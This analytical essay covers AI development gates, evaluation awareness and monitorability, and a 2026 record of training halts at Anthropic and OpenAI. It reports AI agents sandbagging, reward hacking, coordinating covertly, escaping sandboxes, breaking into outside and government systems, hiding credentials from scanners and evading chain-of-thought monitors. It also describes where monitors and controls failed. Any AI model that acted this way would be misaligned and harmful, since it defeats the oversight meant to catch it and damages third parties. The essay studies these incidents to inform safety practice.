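Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can spoil a test even when the results look clear. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two ways a model might exploit this awareness. It can underperform on purpose to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging, or pretend to be more cooperative than it is. Apollo reported evidence of sandbagging in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it tested in 2025. In May 2026, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation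 awareness it had yet observed.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, illustrates how quickly this can change. It reports awareness rates of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. Some models looked for the grading script while they worked. In experiments, covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and less common when they added it. These experiments are better evidence than the rates alone because they show that awareness affects behaviour.

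The size of the error depends on how many tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises a fraction *a* of them and behaves perfectly in those, while it misbehaves at its true rate *r* in the rest. The rate that the staff observe is then

*r* × (1 − *a*).

At 20.6% awareness the test understates the true rate by about a fifth, which a developer could tolerate. At 90% awareness it understates the rate tenfold, so three escape attempts in 200 tasks would suggest a true rate of about 15% instead of 1.5%. A team that wants 30,000 trials in which the model suspects nothing would then have to run 300,000. Staff can make this correction only if they can tell when the model has recognised a test, which they cannot do if the model does not write it down.

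Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. OpenAI recently found that models that reason a lot about how they will be graded (a habit it calls metagaming) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, possibly because a model that believes a test measures persistence will push past a warning to score well. In OpenAI's experiments, the model's beliefs about the test's purpose helped explain the gap. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) notes that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. Because awareness can shift results either way, a developer cannot simply add a safety margin in one direction.

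OpenAI's study also found that models that scored better in the test tended to behave better in real use. A test can give the wrong rate of misbehavior and still rank two models correctly, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than absolute rates.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point, while another model simulates the responses of any tools. Small inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal to the model that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internal computations (white-box access), which might reveal awareness of being tested that the model does not express.

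### Reasoning that people can read

Much of this evidence comes from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. A model that writes "I will copy the answer" and then copies it is easy to catch. Researchers call a model monitorable if monitors can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, because training can reduce it.

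The most direct way to lose the evidence of cheating in a model's reasoning is to let the grader read that reasoning. If the grader penalizes suspicious sentences, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving them out and cheating as before. OpenAI therefore says in its September guidelines that automated graders should not see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Apollo worries about a slower route that this rule does not prevent, in which engineers read the reasoning themselves and keep adjusting the training data until the reasoning looks better. An embedded evaluator could check whether OpenAI's rule is followed by inspecting the grader's code. To check for the slower route, she would need records of what engineers changed and why, and Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this adjustment is acceptable.

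METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade the monitors. In METR's view, testing a model shortly before release cannot settle whether it has learned to do this, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

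The argument is sound, but it complicates the use of a safety gate, because a sudden absence of flags may be a reason to stop training, just as an increase in flags is. Only someone who can see what happened between the increase and the disappearance can tell whether the engineers fixed the model or the model learned to hide the behavior.

Monitorability may also be getting worse because models are becoming more capable. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor, and it proposed in December 2026 that the criteria for letting models pass an initial capability limit should focus on whether people can still monitor them. Such a gate would check that monitoring works before anyone relies on its results.

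### The pilot inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had already tested those means inside OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each organisation examined OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. According to CNA, they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises.

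The two researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. The researchers assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, so the findings do not describe the later system.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore cannot judge how serious the weaknesses were.

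Still, the pilot is the best available evidence that embedded evaluators find things other testers would miss. No test of a finished model could have revealed these weaknesses, because they were in the system around the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) likewise argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. The pilot took two people three weeks, which suggests that a small team can do useful work if it has a narrow question and access to the code.

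The result also affects how much a clean record can be trusted. If there was a gap in a run's monitoring, the absence of flags during that time is weaker evidence than it seemed, and staff would have to review whatever records they still have.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined the broader question of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR tested each company's most capable internal models and collected non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. It wrote a private report for each company, let the companies decide which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report without giving them the right to approve it.

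METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm agents were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). Under motive, it documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived their operators, or both, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to shut it down. It expected that to change considerably within months.

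METR acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its information, so the list of four participants may omit companies that joined and left. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusion. All of these choices would tend to make the report milder, so its central finding is probably not exaggerated.

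The report would be of little use, however, as grounds for stopping a particular run, because it assessed whole companies over a month and was not tied to any single model. A board could learn from it that its safeguards needed to improve before the next generation, but not which checkpoint to put on hold.

### Findings firm enough for a hold

Weak evidence is enough to stop a run for an hour, because a false alarm does little harm, but a hold of several weeks needs stronger evidence. OpenAI works on this principle for reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of its stronger models. Its monitoring system is supposed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false positive, according to Help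 Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

The strongest evidence is a record of something the model did, such as making a connection outside its isolated network. One confirmed case is enough, because clean results in other trials don't change the fact that it happened. If the computer it reached was real, it doesn't matter whether the model thought it was in a test. But the record has to be trustworthy. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them afterwards. An embedded evaluator could then also rely on them without the company vouching for them.

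A rate of misbehaviour can justify a long hold if it has exceeded the limit in a larger retest on new tasks. A clear deterioration from the previous model on the same tests can also justify one, since evaluation awareness distorts comparisons less than absolute rates. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems cited worse results than the predecessor's on alignment tests when the company dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Before relying on such a comparison, staff should check that the two models recognised the tests about equally often. Otherwise the newer model may seem worse only because it was less aware of being tested or misread what the test was for.

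A failure of the tests or monitors can be just as firm a ground for pausing training. If evaluators find a serious gap in the monitoring, or the model recognises most of its tests, the developer loses much of its reason to think the run is safe, even though it has learned nothing bad about the model. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to set blocking thresholds for evaluation awareness. A pause of this kind has the advantage of a clear end, because training can resume once engineers have repaired the monitor or built a better test.

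Other findings are useful mainly as leads. A single flag, an ominous sentence in a chain of thought, a failure an auditor agent produced after thousands of attempts, or a capability estimate with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours should prompt a closer look and perhaps a short pause. Any of them might be the first sign of something serious, but a company that paused training for weeks each time would soon start ignoring its evaluators.

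At the invented company, three attempts in 200 tasks would justify pausing the training run until the larger retest is finished. If the network records showed that the disputed message had reached the outside address, the head of safety could order a longer pause without waiting for the retest, and the two experts could argue about what the model had intended during that pause.

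## What developers have halted, and what their gates missed

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped, delayed or undid work on frontier models for safety reasons at least ten times. Each company made these decisions itself. In about half of the cases, the company acted only after a model had done something that the company's tests had not predicted.

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 after concluding that the model's abilities did not call for the stronger safeguards in its policy. That decision was based on dangerous abilities, so it did not take into account the model's tendency to reward hack, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Anthropic did not detect this tendency until late in training, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic has since been building tools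 to catch such habits earlier.

### Ten halts in 2026

The table relies mainly on the two companies' own accounts, and neither company has disclosed every date.

| Start (2026) | Who decided | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Duration | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Signs of reward hacking during training | Three days of training on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic undid | The same run, from an earlier checkpoint | Three days of training lost | Changes to the training tasks |
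| April | Anthropic | Faulty training tasks outpaced the staff who checked them | Changes to the tasks and software used in reinforcement learning | Repairs and testing | About a month | New certification for every repaired task |
| Before July | OpenAI | Unwanted behaviour during internal use | Internal access to a long-horizon model | Work on the model and its safeguards | Not disclosed | New tests and monitoring |
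| After 20 July | OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | The attack, and test results for Astra | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and tests | At least 10 days, until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
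| 7 August | OpenAI | Test results for Astra | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Work that met the new security rules | Until early September | Safeguards adequate for the Critical level |
| July or August | Anthropic | Breaches during cybersecurity tests | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones | Not disclosed | Ended by 31 August | Better isolation, real-time monitoring and rules for partners |
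| July or August | Anthropic | The same breaches | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Lower-risk training | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Real-time monitoring or manual review |
| 20 September | OpenAI | An agent reached an outside chatbot | The affected run, then all training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Up to 11 days | A confirmed repair and further security testing |
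| Late September | OpenAI | Poor results on alignment tests | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work towards GPT-6.2 | No release reported | None reported |

The entries differ greatly in scope. In April Anthropic stopped engineers from changing its training tasks but did not announce a stop to training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, while other research and work on customer products continued. No company halted nearly all work with its best models until September, and that halt lasted only days.

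It is unclear when OpenAI put its largest run on hold. The run was already on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. If the hold began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it lasted 39 days. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

### What tests and monitoring caught

Tests or monitoring led to four of the ten halts. The least disruptive was Anthropic's in February. Staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that didn't mention one. It was also filling its answers with disclaimers to get a reward that Anthropic had intended for honesty. Anthropic changed the tasks and went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits. If it had noticed them as late as it noticed the problems with Sonnet 3.7, it would have had to discard far more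 training or try to repair the finished model.

By spring, Anthropic was producing new training environments (tasks together with the software that runs and scores them) faster than its staff could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. During the April freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in regular use and reinstated them only after repairs. But Anthropic later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives and left the faulty environments in training.

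To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment supports inspecting training environments before a run, although training on 80 environments known to be flawed is an extreme case. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

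OpenAI's decision on Astra is the closest example of a gate working as intended. Test results suggested that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 7 August the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI was already rebuilding its security because of that attack, so it is hard to know how firmly it would have applied its framework had the attack not happened.

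Tests also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, after it had done worse than its predecessor on alignment. On 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for two newer models. In the passages that thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes, OpenAI reports that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

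Mowshowitz infers from similar scores on such tests that OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, since a model that recognises more of its tests can score the same while behaving worse. But OpenAI's figures are not enough to tell whether this happened with GPT-6.2.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. These agents were supposed to work separately. Two weeks later, one of them used the server to reach the internet.

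An internal team noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server, and a security incident began. The people who led the response still did not know how much the agents were communicating. Security staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and let cybersecurity tests resume. On 8 July, the timeline's date for the completed rebuild, agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.

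The response in early July therefore set the wrong condition for resuming. Staff had repaired the server without establishing why the agents were using it or whether they would try again. A gate that treated the May observation as an alignment incident would also have required evidence about the agents' behaviour.

The tests themselves encouraged that behaviour. In ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the attack, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

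(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents that could not find an answer legitimately looked for one elsewhere, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. Many already had the correct answer by then. They had read public material about the evaluation and believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

OpenAI had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, so the monitors might have done less well at the time, but even half a day would have been ample for staff to read an alert and stop the tests.

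OpenAI's security software raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected its alert to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The company also promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve a restart.

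### The September pause

Those rules were still unclear in practice on 20 September. An agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more questions.

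In its safety case for the run, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The isolation failed, but monitoring did produce an alert. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

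The delay did little damage this time. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but took it seriously because it was the first since the company had strengthened its security. OpenAI abandoned the affected model, even though the scoring software had correctly penalised the behaviour. This was a harsher response than Anthropic's in February, when Anthropic continued training from an earlier checkpoint.

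*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links the wider pause to a different disclosure. A few hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI had said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. That disclosure may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI's own explanation better fits its conditions for resuming training, which required proof that staff had closed the network gap and further attempts to break the system.

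Those attempts exposed flaws beyond the original gap. OpenAI instructed teams of AI agents to escape, and some got out of their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the flaws it found and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It also went further than a simple repair required by keeping frontier training off the live internet entirely, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

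OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the incident on 20 September. But it first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider pause later. If that decision came on 25 September, the day of the announcement, most of the work was on hold for only six days. The public learned of the restart three weeks after it happened, when OpenAI announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

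### Breaches that came to light late

Anthropic found its own breaches after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents dating back to April. Another company ran the test environment and had left internet access open by mistake. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

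Anthropic concedes that it relied largely on the configuration of the testing environment, with no further layer of defence. It monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The victims did not report the activity either, and Anthropic says the two organisations it managed to reach had not detected it.

Anthropic had spent much of the spring improving its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. By its own assessment, this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic also acknowledges that its alignment audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests that reproduce the conditions of these incidents, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate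 solution.

Outside testers can also fail to keep models within a test's limits. On 3 August, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the permitted scope of a test that began on 25 July. The next day it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. UK AISI found and reported the problem involving OpenAI within about ten days of starting the test, much faster than Anthropic discovered its breaches from April.

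OpenAI was slow to discover several other incidents. Its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, in June, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August. During the summer, agents also found developer keys for government data on a Department of Education website and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. According to Condon, the incidents OpenAI disclosed did not appear to expose nonpublic information. Transluce also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

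By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Not all of these incidents were necessarily serious, but the number suggests that the company was running many agents whose actions nobody had examined at the time. If so, a clean record from the summer is weak evidence that its gates were working.

### The part outsiders played

No outsider is known to have ordered any of the ten halts, though outsiders did supply information. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's review. When OpenAI delayed Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

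No one outside the companies had the job of confirming that training had stopped. METR's employee-like access to Anthropic began only in October, after all ten halts had started. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research were at OpenAI between July and August, but they were studying its monitoring. An evaluator with access to computing records could have checked OpenAI's two-week pause while it was happening and established when the wider September pause began.

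The disclosures may misrepresent what usually triggers a halt. A company has little reason to announce that it found a faulty training task and fixed it within days, whereas an attack on another company tends to become public. Tests may therefore cause many more small holds than companies disclose. They may also reveal problems that a company decides not to stop for, which it is even less likely to disclose.

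### Which harms a gate can prevent

A gate can prevent harm during training and testing if its conditions apply before the work starts. Waiting for a test result is not enough, because the test itself may cause the harm. In the July attack and Anthropic's breaches, the developers removed safeguards to measure what their models could do, then gave the models hacking tasks. Adding more such tests to a gate would create more chances for an accident.

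Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before each cyber evaluation that it is isolated, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that every task has a solution. It also asks them to state the limits in the prompt and stop any run that exceeds them. If OpenAI had applied a similar rule about solvable tasks to ExploitGym, it would at least have had to justify keeping tasks that no model had solved. These measures cannot prevent an escape through an unknown flaw, so the monitor still needs the power to stop the run.

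A developer can limit harm from internal use by giving a few employees access first. OpenAI did this with a general-purpose model that could work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model took an hour to find a way around its sandbox and posted its results on a public code-sharing site, although the user had told it to post only to Slack. In another task, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. Existing tests had not predicted these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these incidents, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited access.

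Staged access kept the damage small but did not prevent all of it. Staff quickly closed the public post, but other people had already seen it and used the model's method. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents with the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company rated all the ones it still missed as low severity. One of these was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It failed only because it timed out, so the rating seems too low.

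Release gates are best suited to preventing misuse after release, because before release the developer still controls the model and can add safeguards, restrict access or withhold it. OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

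That is a large improvement, but a determined attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences that can block an answer or an account, so these figures are not estimates of how often an attack would succeed. But they show why a gate has to cover the whole system around a model, including the limits on who can use it.

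A release gate offers almost no protection against theft, because a company that withholds a finished model still has to store its parameters, and they can be stolen before launch. A gate before training can help, because the company can refuse to create a more dangerous model until its security is good enough. Anthropic's work in the spring included security precautions such as reducing the number of accounts with standing access to model parameters and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. If a company discovers a security gap halfway through a run, pausing the run doesn't protect the existing checkpoints, so the company also has to secure or delete them.

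The threat can also come from a developer's own models. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents turned back to the company's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's account describes no theft of model parameters there. Even so, security rules for training have to treat the model being trained as a possible intruder, and defenses designed only against outside hackers may not do that. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the parameters of the research model that had driven it.

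A developer's gate cannot prevent harm from another developer's model. OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to soon be about as capable as its July agents. If OpenAI holds back a model for two weeks, its rivals can keep training and releasing theirs. A developer's findings during a halt can still help other people defend themselves. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI discovered a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions, which protect those who install them from attacks on that flaw by any company's model.

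## How much delay a gate adds

A gate delays a developer whenever staff have to wait for test results before starting the next stage of work, and the delay is longer when a bad result leads to a hold. How much this slows progress depends on how often the developer builds a new generation of models and how much other work continues in the meantime.

### A simple formula

Let *T* be the number of days from one generation of models to the next without a gate, and *E* the days of testing that cannot overlap with other work. Let *p* be the chance that a generation runs into a hold, *H* the length of the hold in days, and *s* the share of capability work that it stops. On average, a generation then takes *E* + *p* × *s* × *H* days longer. Relative pace, the speed of capability progress with the gate divided by the speed without it, is

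*T* / (*T* + *E* + *p* × *s* × *H*).

Suppose the invented company builds a new generation every 120 days, and seven days of testing hold up everything else. One generation in four runs into a four-week hold that stops half of the capability work. Holds then cost 0.25 × 0.5 × 28 = 3.5 days per generation on average, and the relative pace is

120 / (120 + 7 + 3.5) ≈ 92%.

These values are assumptions, but the result doesn't depend heavily on the chance of a hold. If false alarms raised that chance to 64%, the pace would still be 88%. Routine testing delays this company twice as much as holds do, even though holds attract far more attention.

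### An extra year or two

Amodei hopes that slowing down could add "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Suppose that without a gate, models would reach those levels in two years, or about six generations. At 10.5 extra days per generation, the company's gate would add about nine weeks.

Extending two years to three requires cutting the relative pace to two thirds, which means adding 60 days to every 120-day cycle. Extending them to four requires adding 120 days. If testing still adds only seven days, holds have to add the other 53 to gain even one extra year. The company could do this by stopping all capability work for 53 days in every generation. If it kept the example's one-in-four chance of a hold and stopped only half of the work, each hold would have to last 424 days.

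A gate that stops work only after a bad result is therefore unlikely to provide Amodei's extra year. Getting that year would probably take a rule that makes developers wait even when the tests go well, such as a minimum time between generations. Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of progress, but they are part of the developer coordination step, which is separate from the embedded evaluators.

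The time available may also be shrinking. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If the invented company's cycle shortened from 120 days to 60, it would reach the critical level about a year sooner. The same gate would lower its relative pace to 85% but would still add only nine weeks, because the company would still pass through six generations on the way. To get back to the original schedule, the company would have to add 60 days to every 60-day cycle.

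A developer can also move people to safety, which fits more safety work into each generation without slowing it down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its researchers' documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026. The gate in the example lengthens a generation by only 9%, so moving people adds far more working time. Moving people helps less when one experiment has to wait for the result of another, or when researchers need to watch a model in use for months.

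### How long testing takes

Seven days is a guess, and published testing times vary widely. KSL reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ran from 12 August to 29 October and involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and around 15 interviews. METR was studying the pace of Anthropic's research, not whether one model was safe, and nothing indicates that any training waited for its answer. But the assessment does indicate how long a thorough outside inquiry can take.

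The table keeps the example's cycle and holds and changes only the testing time.

| Testing that other work has to wait for | Days | Relative pace |
|---|---|---|
| As long as SecureBio had with Astra | 4 | 94% |
| The invented company's tests | 7 | 92% |
| The 20 working days that the AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs | 28 | 79% |
| As long as METR's assessment of Anthropic | 78 | 60% |

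If every generation had to wait for an inquiry as long as METR's, two years of development would take about three years and four months. Thorough testing could therefore provide Amodei's extra year even if holds remained rare. Developers have good reason to avoid that wait by testing checkpoints while training continues. Embedded evaluators can help because they already know the company's systems and don't have to spend the first weeks of each assessment learning them.

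Testing may still take longer as models improve. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before deployment had become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reached a similar conclusion about measuring the abilities that matter for AI research.

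Bengio and colleagues also note that improvements increasingly come from post-training. A developer can therefore produce better models without starting from scratch, which makes it less clear what counts as a generation. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the invented company put a new model through the same gate every 45 days, its pace would fall to 81%. It might be tempted to call some models minor updates and skip the tests.

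### What makes a hold cheaper

The share *s* is small if a hold stops one run while others continue. Engineers can move the idle computers to another run, and researchers can keep looking for better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024. If a hold stopped only that tenth, and computing power were a good measure of research, a 28-day hold would delay progress by 2.8 days.

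The measure is imperfect because the next product depends on the stopped run. That product may arrive 28 days late even though research for its successor has hardly slowed. AI agents also do more of the research than they did in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If a hold bars staff from using their best agents, it slows the experiments as well as the final run.

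A developer can also catch up after a hold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort roughly triples each year, because staff numbers and computing power for experiments both grow at about that rate. If three times the effort gets the work done three times as fast, the work missed during a 28-day hold would take only about nine days if done a year later, and about three days if done two years later. A hold therefore delays distant milestones by less than its length. The formula for relative pace leaves this out, so it tends to overstate the delay.

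A company can catch up this way only if its resources keep growing during the hold. New chips and employees still arrive, but the company doesn't get the extra speed from a better model until it has that model. The time it recovers therefore depends on whether its progress comes mainly from outside resources or from its own AI.

Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. Better models add to the research effort, more research effort produces more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms produce better models. For the loop to sustain an acceleration without any growth in staff or computing power, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

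- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, which they put at about 1;
- how much a better model adds to research effort, which is the least certain of the three;
- how much models improve for a given gain in algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 6.5.

They measure model ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks. With these estimates, one more point has to raise research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. To test this, they compare two Claude models 16 points apart. They assume the earlier model had roughly no effect on productivity, while engineers at Anthropic said a recent model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or a 9% gain per point. Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives about 0.6, well short of 1.

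On that estimate, progress still depends on growing staff and computing power, and a developer that stops can make up some of the lost time. But the estimate is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect of each additional point to grow. In a METR (2026) note, two of them call the calibration very loose and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

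### Keeping a new model from the company's own staff

A gate on internal deployment can slow research even if no training run stops. Suppose a finished model would let staff do research *u* times as fast, but the company withholds it for *d* days. In that time they do *d* days' worth of work at the old speed, when they could have done *u* × *d*. Making up the difference at the new speed takes

(*u* × *d* − *d*) / *u* = *d* × (1 − 1/*u*) days.

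If *u* is 1.5 and the company withholds the model from staff for 30 days, it loses ten days of progress at the faster rate. If it did this with every generation, on top of the tests and holds in the example, its relative pace would fall from 92% to 85%. Withholding the models would then add about as much delay as all the other tests and holds combined.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that research speeds up by 9% per point on Epoch's index gives a rough check on *u*. Frontier models have lately gained 14 points a year on that index, or about 4.6 points in 120 days. At that rate, one new generation speeds up research by a factor of 1.09^4.6, or about 1.5. The true factor for recent models may well have been lower, because the 9% comes from employees' generous estimates.

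OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. If research speed were proportional to each of these, *u* would be 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 or 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7, and a 30-day wait would set research back 9 or 12 days. These delays are close to the one in the example, but some researchers may have imagined losing their agents altogether. A gate would leave them with the previous model, so withholding a single model would probably slow them less.

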